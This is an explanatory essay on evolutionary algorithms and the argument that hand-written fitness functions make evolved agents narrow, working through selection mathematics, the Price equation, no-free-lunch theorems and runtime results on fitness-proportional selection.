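# Hand-written fitness functions and the narrowness of evolved agents

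## How an evolutionary algorithm breeds agents

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method loosely modelled on biological evolution. It scores each candidate solution in a population by how well it does, then builds the next population mostly from the high scorers, copying some and altering others. The rule that produces the scores is called the fitness function, and in most engineering uses a person writes it. Engineers have used evolutionary algorithms to design circuit layouts, factory schedules and airfoil shapes. They have also used them to breed agents, which are programs that observe their surroundings and act in them, such as one that controls a robot or plays a game.

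Researchers disagree about whether agents bred this way are bound to be narrow. Karimpanal (2020), in *Neuro-evolutionary Frameworks for Generalized Learning Agents*, argued that optimising behaviour against a specific, hand-written fitness function "inevitably" reduces generality, and that such functions often lead to unwanted behaviour. Others blame the rule for choosing parents, the use of any fixed goal, or the small range of situations in which candidates are scored. Some defend the hand-written score and think it works well as long as the program that computes it is sound. These positions concern different steps of the same algorithm, so they are hard to judge without knowing what each step does.

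### Holland and his predecessors

Several computer scientists independently came up with evolutionary algorithms in the 1950s and 1960s. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) lists Box, Friedman, Bledsoe and Bremermann among the earliest, all of whose systems selected the fittest in some way. Rechenberg's "evolution strategies" tuned numerical parameters, at first with a population of two, a parent and its mutated offspring. Fogel, Owens and Walsh evolved finite-state machines, which are simple programs that switch between a fixed set of internal states, and they too relied on mutation alone.

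The best-known version, the genetic algorithm, came from John Holland and his students at the University of Michigan. Mitchell, in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996), counts Holland's use of a whole population together with crossover, the exchange of parts between two parents, as a major innovation. Rechenberg and Fogel wanted to solve particular problems, whereas Holland wanted to formally describe adaptation as it happens in nature and find ways to bring its mechanisms into computers. Holland's *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975, new edition 1992) takes its illustrations from genetics, economics, game-playing, pattern recognition, control and the central nervous system.

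Most later users had more practical aims. Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021) point out in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* that most genetic algorithms have been developed for optimisation. The fitness value, which stands in for survival and reproduction in a model of nature, came to represent what the engineer wants.

### Turning an agent into a string

An evolutionary algorithm breeds agents by copying, cutting and altering them, so each agent first needs a standard written form, called the encoding. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives the example of a robot that has to get from the entrance of a space to its exit in at most 100 moves. Each move takes two binary digits (00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward, 11 for right), so a string of 200 digits describes a complete route. The program scores a string by having the robot follow it and counting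 the steps left to the exit, with fewer steps giving a higher fitness.

That robot never reacts to anything, but Robert Axelrod, also at Michigan, encoded agents that do. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Axelrod's agents based each move on the previous three turns. Those turns have 64 possible histories, so a string of 64 letters, each C or D, specifies an agent's move after each one. Six more letters supplied an imaginary history for the opening move. There are 2^70 such strings, far too many to try one by one.

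Many researchers now evolve neural networks, using a string that lists the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit acts on the next. *A biological perspective on evolutionary computation* (Miikkulainen and Forrest, 2021) describes the usual arrangement. The program decodes the string into a network, the network receives observations from an environment and controls an agent in it, and the agent's overall performance becomes the string's fitness. Because this single number is enough, nobody has to know the correct action at any moment, which is a large part of the method's appeal for breeding agents. It also means that the number has to capture everything the designer wants from the agent.

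### The loop

With an encoding and a fitness function in hand, the simple genetic algorithm in Mitchell's textbook runs as follows.

1. Create a population of N random strings.
2. Decode each string and compute its fitness.
3. Pick two parents, with a probability that rises with fitness. The program may pick the same string more than once.
4. With a set probability (0.7 is a typical value), cut both parents at a random point and swap the parts after the cut. Otherwise the two offspring are exact copies of the parents.
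5. Go through each offspring position by position and change each digit with a small probability, such as 0.001.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are N offspring, discard the old population, and return to step 2.

Each pass is called a generation, and a run typically lasts 50 to 500 generations or more. Almost every step involves chance, so two runs on the same problem can go quite differently, and researchers commonly report averages over many runs.

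### One generation by hand

Step 3 leaves open how the probability should rise with fitness. Holland's original answer was fitness-proportional selection, in which a candidate's chance of becoming a parent equals its share of the population's total fitness. If f_i is the fitness of candidate i and Σf is the sum over the whole population, the probability is

p_i = f_i / Σf

and over N draws the candidate can expect N·p_i copies among the parents. Since Σf is N times the average fitness, N·p_i is the same thing as the candidate's fitness divided by the average. A candidate twice as good as the average gets two places among the parents, in expectation, and one half as good gets half a place. The scores must not be negative, or the formula would yield negative probabilities. Another name for the rule is roulette-wheel selection: give every candidate a slice of the wheel in proportion to its fitness,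 and spin N times.

Take four strings of five digits, and let the fitness be simply the number of ones. The total is 10 and the average 2.5.

| String | Fitness | Probability per draw | Expected copies in four draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10010 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 01101 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 00100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 11101 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

A string can only be copied a whole number of times, and in small populations the actual number of copies can differ greatly from the expected number. The best string, 11101, has an expected 1.6 copies, but it has a 0.6 chance of losing each spin and so about a 13 per cent chance of losing all four. Suppose a more typical set of spins picks 11101 twice and 10010 and 01101 once each, leaving 00100 without offspring.

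Suppose the algorithm pairs 11101 with 10010 and cuts both after the third digit. The first parent splits into 111 and 01, the second into 100 and 10. Swapping the tails produces 11110 and 10001, which have four ones and two ones, as their parents did. Crossover moves digits between strings without changing any of them, so with this fitness function it never alters a pair's total fitness. But it can change where the ones sit in each string, and the offspring 11110 has a one in the fourth place, which 11101 lacked.

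The other pair, 11101 and 01101, passes through uncrossed, as step 4 allows. Finally, one mutation changes the second digit of 10001 from zero to one, giving 11001. (At a rate of 0.001 per digit, a population of twenty digits would have a mutation about once in fifty generations, so this one is included for illustration.) The new population is 11110, 11001, 11101 and 01101, with fitnesses 4, 3, 4 and 3. The average fitness has risen from 2.5 to 3.5.

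### How much selection gains on average

Some of that rise was luck. The part that selection can be expected to deliver has an exact formula. The expected fitness of a single parent is the sum of each candidate's fitness times its probability of being the one picked:

Σ p_i·f_i = Σf² / Σf

where Σf² is the sum of the squared fitnesses. Divide top and bottom by N, and the right-hand side becomes the average of the squares divided by the average fitness. The variance, the usual measure of how widely the scores spread, is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Substituting it gives

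expected fitness of a parent = average + variance / average

The expected gain in average fitness from one round of proportional selection is therefore the variance divided by the average. For the four strings, the squared fitnesses are 4, 9, 1 and 16, which sum to 30. Dividing by the total fitness of 10 gives an expected parent average of 3.0. The variance is 30/4 − 2.5² = 1.25, and 1.25 / 2.5 = 0.5, which is the increase from 2.5 to 3.0. In the example, the selected parents by chance averaged 3.25. Crossover left that average unchanged, and the beneficial mutation raised it by 0.25 to 3.5.

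The identity shows that selection depends on differences in score. If all candidates score the same, the variance is zero and so is the gain, however good or bad they are. The formula contains only scores, so two agents with the same score are interchangeable to the algorithm, even if one reached it by a method that would work anywhere and the other by a trick that works once.

### Why copying and variation need each other

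Karimpanal describes the two halves of the loop as exploitation, which copies good candidates unchanged, and exploration, which applies crossover and mutation to the others. The search stalls if either half is missing.

Copying alone produces nothing new. Goldberg and Deb's *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* shows that if proportional selection acts repeatedly with no variation, each type's share of the population after t rounds is proportional to its starting share times its fitness to the power t. In a large population that begins with equal numbers of the four strings, 11101 would hold 40 per cent after one round, 53 per cent after two, 79 per cent after five and about 95 per cent after ten. The average fitness climbs towards 4 and levels off, and 11111 never appears because it was not in the starting population.

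Variation alone does no better on any problem of realistic size. If the program picked parents without regard to fitness, crossover would leave the average number of ones unchanged, and mutation would push it towards half the string's length, the average for random strings. A random five-digit string has a one in 32 chance of being all ones, so random guessing would soon find the answer here. With a hundred digits, the odds are one in about 10 to the power of 30. Mutation also does more harm as candidates improve. For example, four of the five possible single-digit changes to 11101 make it worse.

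The example also shows why most genetic algorithms use both crossover and mutation. Only one of the original strings, 10010, has a one in the fourth place, and its fitness is just 2. The chance that it is not chosen as any of the four parents is 0.8 to the fourth power, or 41 per cent. Every surviving string would then have a zero in the fourth place, and only mutation could change it to a one. If 10010 does survive, crossover can pass its fourth digit to better strings, as it did above, and in the next generation a cut after the fourth digit would combine 11110 and 11101 into 11111.

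Researchers have long disagreed about whether crossover or mutation matters more. The tradition that began with Holland treats crossover as the main operator and mutation as a safeguard against permanently losing a digit, while the early evolution strategies did not use crossover. Mitchell thinks the balance between crossover, mutation and selection is what matters, and that the right balance depends on the fitness function and the encoding.

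Selection pressure is how strongly the algorithm favours its better candidates. Progress is very slow when the pressure is too low. When it is too high, the offspring of a few early leaders fill the population before the search has found anything really good, leaving little variety to work with. This is called premature convergence. Proportional selection has a reputation for managing the pressure badly, and *Theoretical Analysis of Fitness-Proportional Selection* proves that on long strings this method will almost certainly fail to solve even the count-the-ones problem in a reasonable (polynomial) time.

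Users can also choose other selection rules. Rank selection sorts the population by fitness and allots offspring by rank, ignoring the size of the gaps between scores. Tournament selection draws two candidates at random and makes the fitter one a parent, either always or with a fixed probability such as 0.75. Elitism can be added to such rules to carry the best few candidates into the next generation unchanged. It would have prevented a loss in Mitchell's worked example, where the average fitness of the four strings rises from 3 to 3.5 in one generation but the best string, with a fitness of 6, disappears.

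### What a person decides

None of this happens until somebody has made a series of choices, and each of them limits what kind of agent can come out.

The encoding determines which agents are possible. A list of 100 moves cannot describe a robot that checks its surroundings before turning, so no fitness function can breed such a robot from those strings. Axelrod's strings can describe a player that retaliates, but not one that keeps punishing a defection for ten turns.

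The operators determine which agents the search can easily reach from the ones it has. Crossover with a single cut needed two generations to assemble 11111, because the missing digit had to go into the middle of a string that was already correct at both ends. Crossover with two cuts could have done it in one generation. The algorithm also has numerical settings, and there is no agreed way to choose them. In De Jong's 1975 experiments, populations of 50 to 100, a crossover rate of about 0.6 and a mutation rate of 0.001 worked best. Grefenstette later used one genetic algorithm to tune another on the same test problems, and arrived at a population of 30, a crossover rate of 0.95 and a mutation rate of 0.01. Mitchell doubts that anyone could state general principles for these settings in advance.

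Then there is the fitness function. The robot's score counts the steps between its final position and the exit and nothing else. A robot that scrapes along every wall gets the same number as one that touches none, provided they stop in the same place. If the designer cares about the walls, the designer has to write that in. (In nature nobody writes a score, and an organism's fitness is just a matter of how many offspring it leaves.)

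The designer's last choice is the test conditions, which are the environments, starting positions, opponents or inputs on which candidates are scored. In the robot problem, these are one layout and one entrance. This choice is easy to overlook because it often sits in the same piece of code as the fitness function, which defines what counts as doing well. A designer can change either without changing the other, for example by keeping the distance to the exit as the score but averaging it over fifty different layouts.

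This distinction has no meaning for the five-digit strings, since 11101 has four ones wherever it is, but an agent can do well in one place and badly in another. A string of moves that takes the robot to the exit of one building would probably run it into a wall in the next. A network that steers by its sensors might cope in both, or it might have learned only the first building's sequence of turns, and we couldn't tell which from its score in the first building. Karimpanal complains of this kind of failure, in which a solution's performance drops sharply on new tasks or in new environments.

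Generality is how well an agent performs in conditions that played no part in its selection. To measure it, an experimenter divides the conditions before the run into a set S, used during evolution, and a set T, held back to test the finished agents. Fitness is an agent's average score over S, and generality is its average score over T. Selection acts only on fitness, so generality improves only to the extent that whatever raises scores in S also raises them in T. The measure depends on the choice of T. For example, a robot that navigates fifty unfamiliar buildings generalizes across floor plans but may still fail on a wet floor.

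## The argument that a hand-written score costs generality

Karimpanal sees the same narrowness in evolutionary algorithms, deep learning and reinforcement learning. Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, and reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial, error and reward. An image classifier can fail when someone alters a single pixel, and an agent that needed millions of moves to learn one Atari game is usually no use at another. Karimpanal thinks evolutionary algorithms should have done better, because the field began as an attempt to reproduce the way general intelligence arose in nature. He argues that they have failed, and says what to do about it, in five steps.

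1. An evolutionary algorithm optimises its agents for one specific fitness function, which a person defines by hand.
2. Optimising for that function inevitably makes the agents less general.
3. Writing the function is counterintuitive, and often leads to behaviour that its author neither expected nor wanted.
4. Animals acquire many skills, a lot of them general, without any explicit objective.
5. Designers should therefore drop the function and let survival in an environment settle which agents reproduce.

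Karimpanal describes the mechanisms qualitatively and predicts their effects but reports no experiment, so his argument rests on the logic of these steps and on the comparison with animals.

### Relaxed selection

Karimpanal calls the process in step 5 relaxed selection, in which nobody computes a score. The agents live in a simulated world with, for example, scarce food and predators, and any agent that survives long enough to copy itself does so, with occasional mutations. Even a simple agent that would have scored badly can therefore reproduce. He expects the early generations to be simple self-copiers, with mutation gradually adding more complex agents and a wider range of behaviour.

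The designer then works on building a realistic world instead of perfecting a fitness function. In Karimpanal's view, fitness remains, but the environment implicitly encodes it as "a more generalized fitness function", because staying alive in a rich world takes many different skills. He also suggests running the process on physical robots, which would avoid inaccurate simulations but make training much longer and wear out the hardware.

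Karimpanal (2018) tried a forerunner of the idea on toy problems in *A Self-Replication Basis for Designing Complex Agents*. The agents were lists of whole numbers between 1 and 100. A list could copy itself only if it consisted of the prime numbers in order, starting from 2, with none missing or repeated. The program deleted all lists that failed this test. One copy in five gained or lost a number at random. Longer lists had no advantage.

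The population grew so quickly that the computation became unmanageable when the lists were only about five long. Karimpanal then had the program periodically delete the shorter lists, and it found all the primes up to 100 in about a minute on an ordinary desktop computer. But this deletion added a hand-written preference for long lists. He had also written the rule about primes, which he acknowledged resembled a fitness function. The experiment therefore shows that a pass-or-fail rule can drive a search when short lists are also deleted, but leaves open whether an environment can replace hand-written rules.

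### Learned behaviour that becomes innate

Karimpanal concedes that relaxed selection would be slow, and hopes that learning would speed it up through the Baldwin effect, which James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. If some prey animals can learn to dodge a predator, more of them survive, and those that learn soonest survive best. Their offspring do not inherit what they learned, but over many generations selection favours faster learning, until the animals dodge by instinct.

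Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated the effect with a deliberately extreme problem. Each agent was a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2^20 (about a million) settings was any good. A gene could fix a connection as present or absent, or leave it open for the agent to guess. Each agent had 1,000 guesses in its lifetime, and the sooner it found the right combination, the higher its fitness.

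An agent born with ten connections correctly fixed and ten left open has a one in 1,024 chance of success on each guess, and so about a 62 per cent chance of succeeding within its lifetime. Without learning, the same ten correct genes would not raise its score. Learning therefore let selection favour partly correct agents, and the population reached the solution after far fewer than a million agents. The same search without learning never solved the problem. Selection for fixing the last few connections was weak, however, because an agent with two still open needs only four guesses on average.

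Karimpanal expects something similar in his simulated world. Agents born with an aversion to copying themselves would die out. Among the rest, those that learned to forage or avoid predators would live longer and leave more copies, and their descendants would eventually be born with these skills. He imagines later generations that quickly learn to make tools, build enclosures and exchange survival strategies.

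This is less certain to help generality than Karimpanal suggests. Mitchell and Forrest explain that the Baldwin effect needs a stable environment, in which the best thing to learn stays the same. The effect fixes in the genes whatever past conditions kept rewarding, so an agent born with a habit suited to those conditions could do worse in new ones than an agent that still had to learn. Karimpanal is counting on agents to inherit broad dispositions that help with almost any task, like the human aversion to hunger and pain. That could happen, but the Baldwin effect alone does not guarantee it.

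He also supposes that earlier studies of the effect probably got narrow results because they used traditional evolutionary algorithms. That description fits Hinton and Nowlan, who wrote their score in advance, but not a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman that he also cites. Mitchell and Forrest point out that agents in that simulation reproduced once they had stored enough energy, without a predefined fitness function.

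### The difficulties he admits

Under relaxed selection, the population has no fixed size and grows exponentially. Karimpanal accepts that running all the agents may soon become impossible, and suggests running only a representative sample or adding artificial extinctions like those in his earlier paper. A world detailed enough to require general skills would also need a lot of computing power. Existing learning methods may be too rigid for some of the behaviour he hopes for, such as working out which tasks depend on which.

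The last difficulty is controlling the agents' behaviour. Because the process runs by itself, agents may succeed through behaviour that nobody wants, and Karimpanal says that people or safety mechanisms may have to weed it out frequently. This considerably weakens step 3, because if unwanted behaviour also appears without a hand-written score, such a score cannot be its only cause. Whoever weeds out the behaviour also applies their own standard to decide which agents continue, which is part of what a fitness function does.

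### When optimising a score loses generality

Step 2 carries most of the argument, and there is a real mechanism behind it. The identity for proportional selection, in which average fitness rises by the variance divided by the average, is a special case of a more general result. Paixão, Badkobeh and colleagues (2015), in *Toward a unifying framework for evolutionary processes*, describe it as the Price equation, which gives the change in the average of any property z of a population, whether or not anybody selects for z. For proportional selection on a fitness f, leaving mutation and crossover aside, it becomes

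expected change in average z = Cov(f, z) / average f

The covariance, Cov(f, z), is the average of f·z minus the product of the averages of f and z. It is positive if agents with a high f tend to have a high z, and negative if they tend to have a low z. If z is fitness itself, the covariance is the variance of f, which gives the earlier formula.

Now let z be generality, the average score in the held-back conditions T. Suppose four robots have fitnesses of 2, 3, 1 and 4 in the building used for selection and would score 5, 3, 4 and 2 in unfamiliar buildings. The average fitness is 2.5, the average generality is 3.5, and the products average 7.75. The covariance is 7.75 − 8.75 = −1, so one round of selection changes average generality by −1/2.5 = −0.4, from 3.5 to 3.1, while average fitness rises from 2.5 to 3.0. If the same robots would score 3, 4, 2 and 5 in the unfamiliar buildings, the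 covariance is +1.25 and average generality rises to 4.0.

The covariance will be negative if generality lowers the score. A robot that stops to look around before each turn uses up some of its 100 moves, so in tests in a single building it may score lower than a robot with the route built in. If an ability doesn't affect the score, such as coping with wet floors when every test floor is dry, the expected covariance is zero, and the ability's average level drifts up or down by chance. Mutation also tends to lower that level, because a random change to a working ability is more likely to break it than to improve it.

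A narrow score can strip agents of generality, but the claim that a hand-written score inevitably does so is much stronger. It would require that no score a person could write has a positive covariance with generality, and it is easy to write one that does. If the designer scores each robot by its average distance from the exit over fifty layouts, robots score well by coping with different layouts, even though a person wrote the function and the algorithm optimises it.

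Karimpanal comes close to making this objection himself. He grants that researchers have made considerable progress by training on whole distributions of tasks, but complains that the choice of distribution is "often arbitrary, and poorly justified". He may well be right, and a badly chosen set of layouts will leave out things that matter. But the builder of a simulated world also has to decide how much food there is and what the predators can do.

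The random agents of the first generation are good at nothing, so they have hardly any generality to lose. By "loss", Karimpanal must therefore mean that the finished agents are less general than agents bred in some other way would have been. To support that claim, somebody would have to run both methods and compare the results.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem adds

Some readers may suspect that mathematics has already settled the matter. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorem for search, which concerns a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. As *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) puts the result, all search algorithms perform equally well when one averages, with equal weight, over every function that assigns scores to candidates. In symbols, for any two algorithms A and B,

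Σ_f P(y_1, …, y_m | f, A) = Σ_f P(y_1, …, y_m | f, B)

where y_1 to y_m are the scores of the first m different candidates that the algorithm tries, and the sum runs over all the functions f.

An example with three candidates, a, b and c, and two possible scores, 0 and 1, shows why. There are eight possible scoring functions, one for each way to assign the scores. Suppose one algorithm always tries a and then b, while another tries a and then picks b if a scored 1 and c if it scored 0. The first fails to find a score of 1 only when a and b both score 0, which happens in two of the eight functions. The second fails only when a and c both score 0, which also happens in two. Using a's score to choose the next candidate doesn't help because, across all eight functions, that score carries no information about b or c.

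Real problems are not like that, and the theorem does not assume that they are. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that the equal weighting is a mathematical tool and that nobody should take it as a description of the world. What matters in practice is how well an algorithm fits the problems it will meet. If P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f, then the probability that algorithm A achieves performance φ is

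P(φ | A) = Σ_f P(φ | f, A) · P(f)

One factor depends only on the algorithm and the other only on the world, so an algorithm does well if the problems it handles well are also the likely ones. Without some assumption about P(f), we have no formal reason to prefer an algorithm that climbs towards high scores to one that climbs down from them. Knowing that real problems are unevenly spread is not enough, since the spread might favour the other algorithm. However, for functions of real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* concludes that the theorem fails except in a few extreme cases of little practical importance.

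For the argument about generality, the theorem mainly limits what anyone can ask for. No search method is good on every conceivable problem, so it makes no sense to demand general agents without saying what they should be general over. But the theorem does not support step 2, because it concerns how well an algorithm finds high scores, whereas step 2 concerns how the finished agents behave in new conditions. Wolpert describes a companion theorem for learning from examples that comes closer, since it deals with cases outside the training data, but it also makes all methods equal under a uniform average. Neither theorem depends on who wrote the score, so relaxed selection is not exempt when considered as a way of searching for good agents.

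Karimpanal raises the theorem for a different reason, to argue that the wide usefulness of animal skills does not violate it, because those skills work only on a subset of all possible problems. Humans can walk and use language, but they cannot jump over a tall building or talk to other species, and their survival seldom depended on either. Moving objects by thought would be useful, but physics rules it out. Evolution therefore produces only skills that are both feasible and useful for passing on genes in a particular environment.

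This reply is sound and consistent with Wolpert's point about fit, but it weakens step 4. If animals have broad skills because they face a broad range of problems in their surroundings, that range might explain the breadth by itself, and the absence of a written objective would have little to do with it. Natural evolution also differs from a genetic algorithm in timescale, population size and the complexity of the bodies it works on, so comparing the two cannot show that the objective is the cause.

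### Fitness in nature

Karimpanal draws the contrast with nature partly in terms of the selection rule: traditional algorithms select in proportion to fitness, and nature is more relaxed. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene frequencies change, does not bear this out. One of its standard models, the Wright–Fisher model, replaces a population of fixed size N in each generation by drawing N offspring at random. *Evolutionary regimes determine the accuracy of epistasis inference from temporal genetic data* gives the chance that a draw yields type a as

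p_a = z_a·F_a / Σ z_b·F_b

where z_a is the type's share of the population, F_a is its fitness, and the sum runs over all types. This is the roulette wheel again, with identical individuals grouped together.

The word "fitness" can be confusing here. Paixão and colleagues explain that population geneticists typically define an organism's fitness as its expected number of offspring, while in evolutionary computation fitness is the value of the objective function. Under the geneticists' definition, it is nearly a truism that organisms reproduce in proportion to their fitness.

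The main distinction is between assigned and implicit fitness. In most engineering uses, fitness is assigned, meaning that a rule written outside the simulated world computes it. In nature it is implicit, and is just the number of offspring an organism leaves. Mitchell and Forrest call the two kinds exogenous and endogenous. Either can be used with the same selection rule. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, for instance, uses the Wright–Fisher model from biology to evolve networks that produce their own offspring's genes, but it assigns their fitness. Each network's relative fertility is its accuracy at a classification task divided by the population's total accuracy.

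Relaxed selection lets any agent that lasts long enough reproduce, but it still favors types that leave more offspring. Suppose two types both last long enough, but one leaves 1.0 offspring per agent in each generation and the other leaves 1.1. The ratio of the second type to the first grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The table starts with 500 agents of each type. The last column shows the numbers expected, ignoring chance fluctuations, when the program deletes agents at random, whatever their type, to keep the total at 1,000.

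| Generation | Ratio of faster to slower | Faster type, no limit | Slower type, no limit | Slower type, total held at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1,300 | 500 | 278 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 5,400 | 500 | 85 |
| 50 | 117 | 58,700 | 500 | 8 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 6.9 million | 500 | less than 1 |

With unlimited room, the slower type survives indefinitely, as Karimpanal says it would. But no computer has unlimited room, and once the program caps the population, the slower type nearly disappears within 50 generations. If n_1 and n_2 are the current numbers of the slower and faster types, the slower type's chance of filling each place in the next generation is 1.0·n_1 / (1.0·n_1 + 1.1·n_2). This is fitness-proportional selection, with the number of offspring as the fitness. Karimpanal's account of the simulated world relies on differences in offspring number, because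 he expects agents that live longer to leave more offspring and spread.

Relaxed selection can therefore reduce generality too. If the slower type is slower because it maintains abilities it never needs in its present world, those abilities disappear with it. The Price equation applies as before, with offspring numbers in place of scores.

The example holds the two offspring numbers constant, but in a richer world they might change. If the slower type could live on food that the faster type cannot eat, it might have more offspring as it became rarer, and both types could persist. Implicit fitness allows for this automatically because it depends on what else is alive. An author can get some of the same effect with an assigned score by having agents compete against each other, but only in the respects the author has thought of.

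### Four possible culprits

What Karimpanal calls the traditional approach is a package, and any part of it could be responsible for narrow agents.

- **The selection rule.** Copying agents in proportion to their scores may let a few early specialists take over the population. If so, another rule with the same score and the same conditions should give more general agents.
- **The fixed objective.** Perhaps any goal that stays the same throughout a run steers the search badly, however sensibly someone chose it. Changing the selection rule would then help little, and the remedy would be to search without such a goal.
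- **The test conditions.** Agents that meet only one building have no reason to become good at others. In that case the same score, averaged over more varied conditions, should be enough.
- **The human author.** People may be bad at writing down what they want. The trouble should then ease if the fitness comes from somewhere else, even with the rule and the conditions unchanged.

Relaxed selection would replace the proportional rule, the written objective and the author's score at once, and it would probably change the test conditions too, because it needs a much more detailed world. Even if it bred more general agents, we could not tell from that result alone which of these changes caused the improvement.

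## The view that proportional selection is at fault

Fitness-proportional selection depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so it is affected by things unrelated to which agents are better. Depending on how the scores are spread, it can apply hardly any selection pressure, or so much that one agent's offspring fill the population in two generations. On this view, evolved agents disappoint because proportional selection handles reasonable scores badly, and a better selection rule would fix the problem.

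### Scores that lie close together

Adding 100 to the score of each of the four strings in the earlier example changes their scores from 2, 3, 1 and 4 to 102, 103, 101 and 104. The ranking, the gaps between scores and the variance of 1.25 stay the same, but the average rises from 2.5 to 102.5. The expected gain from one round of selection, which is the variance divided by the average, therefore drops from 0.5 to about 0.012. The best string's chance of winning a spin falls from 40 per cent to 25.4 per cent, while the worst string's rises from 10 per cent to 24.6 per cent.

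Proportional selection also weakens without an added constant, because a successful search raises the average score. Suppose that a string's score is the number of ones among its n digits, and that each digit is a one with probability q, independently of the others. The average score is then nq and the variance is nq(1 − q). The expected gain per round is the variance divided by the average, or 1 − q. It falls from 0.5 at the start, when q is 0.5, to 0.1 when q reaches 0.9.

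Mutation works against selection. If it flips each of a string's n digits with probability 1/n, the average string, with a fraction q of ones, loses q ones per generation and gains 1 − q, a net loss of 2q − 1. Selection's gain of 1 − q offsets this loss when 1 − q = 2q − 1, which gives q = 2/3. On this rough calculation, the average string stops improving at about two-thirds ones, however long the strings are.

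### One score far ahead

In a population of 100 agents where 99 score 1 and one scores 99, the leader holds 99 of the 198 points, or half the wheel, and gets 50 of the next 100 places on average. If its copies are exact, they hold 99 per cent of the wheel in the next round. Two rounds of selection therefore replace nearly all of the other 99 agents, including any whose descendants would eventually have overtaken the leader.

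This is premature convergence in its most extreme form. Mutation can still alter the copies, but the search has only one starting point, and crossover between near-identical parents produces nothing new. A tournament of three would spread the leader more slowly. Its expected share of the population would be about 3 per cent after one round, 24 per cent after three and 91 per cent after five. It would spread at the same rate if it scored 2 instead of 99, because tournament selection depends only on the ranking of scores.

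### A task the roulette wheel cannot finish

Frank Neumann, Pietro Oliveto and Carsten Witt proved in 2009 how serious the lack of pressure can be. The algorithm in *Theoretical Analysis of Fitness-Proportional Selection* starts with μ random strings of n bits. In each generation it spins the roulette wheel μ times to choose parents, copies each parent, flipping each bit with probability 1/n, and replaces the whole population with the copies. It uses no crossover, and a string's score is its number of ones.

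The theorem covers every population size that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the length of the strings. With probability 1 − 2^(−n^(1−o(1))), the algorithm needs at least 2^(n^(1−o(1))) generations to produce even one string with more than 99.7 per cent ones. Here o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows, so the waiting time is nearly exponential in n, and the chance of a shorter wait is tiny.

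Near the maximum score, proportional selection makes too few copies of the best strings to offset their losses to mutation. About half the digits of a random string are ones, and selection favours ones, so scores much below n/2 practically never appear. Since no score can exceed n, the best string scores at most about twice the average and can expect at most about two copies. Each copy escapes mutation with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is about 37 per cent for long strings. That leaves at most about 0.74 unmutated copies per string, so the group of best strings shrinks by at least about a quarter per generation unless mutation turns lower-scoring strings into replacements. This rarely happens near the maximum score, because nearly every digit is already a one.

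The proof makes this rigorous by giving each string a weight of 8 to the power of its number of ones and adding up the weights across the population. Once the total is high enough for strings near the limit to be present, it shrinks by about 4 per cent per generation on average. The theorem also holds for any other score whose highest value is at most twice its lowest, which includes any score with a large enough constant added.

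In *Lower Bounds for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms via Negative Multiplicative Drift*, Doerr (2020) improved the bound to a truly exponential one that holds for populations of any size. Doerr also cites a proof by Oliveto and Witt that the algorithm still fails with crossover, but the proof covers only populations smaller than about the fourth root of the string length.

The same paper shows that other selection rules have this problem too. In one example, an algorithm keeps the better half of its offspring as parents and gives each of them two offspring on average. It selects only by rank, yet it needs more than 13 million evaluations to find a string of 500 ones. At a mutation rate of 1/n, the best candidates need more than about 2.72 expected copies (the number e) to maintain their numbers. A tournament of two gives the best candidate slightly less than two, so it fails too, while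 a tournament of three gives enough. The theorem is therefore about weak selection without elitism, and the roulette wheel is one common cause of weak selection.

### Two repairs

One repair is to stretch the scores before spinning the wheel. *Theoretical Analysis of Fitness-Proportional Selection* replaces a score g with (μ − 1)^g, so each extra 1 in a string multiplies its slice by μ − 1. The best string's slice is then at least as large as those of all the lower-scoring strings together, so each spin has at least a 50 per cent chance of picking a string with the top score. For the four strings, μ − 1 is 3 and the slices become 9, 27, 3 and 81, which gives the best string a 67.5 per cent chance. Adding 100 to every score would multiply every slice by the same number and leave these chances unchanged. If the population is at least of order log n, the repaired algorithm finds the string of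 all ones in an expected number of evaluations of order μn.

In *Runtime Analysis of Fitness-Proportionate Selection on Linear Functions*, Dang, Eremeev and Lehre (2019) extended both the failure and the repair to scores in which each digit has its own weight. With a mutation rate of 1/n and a population somewhat larger than n², the unrepaired algorithm again needs exponential time, and their formula gives a limit of about 99.4 per cent correct digits. For whole-number weights, they also showed that a gentler stretching is enough, replacing the score f with c^f, where c is any constant above e. Each extra point then multiplies a string's slice by more than 2.72, which makes up for the copies that mutation spoils.

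Their other repair keeps the scores unchanged and lowers the mutation rate to the order of 1/n². With 100 digits, only about one offspring in a hundred differs from its parent, so even a small advantage has time to accumulate. But the search becomes slow. For counting ones, the guarantee requires a population of order n² log n, and the bound on the number of evaluations grows like n⁴ log² n. A simple hill climber that mutates a single string and keeps the better version needs only about n log n evaluations.

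*On Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms Optimizing Fitness Functions with a Plateau* (2020) found the same pattern on a task in which all the strings close to the best one tie for second place. Tournament selection solves it in polynomial time, while proportional selection needs exponential time at the usual mutation rate but polynomial time at the lower one.

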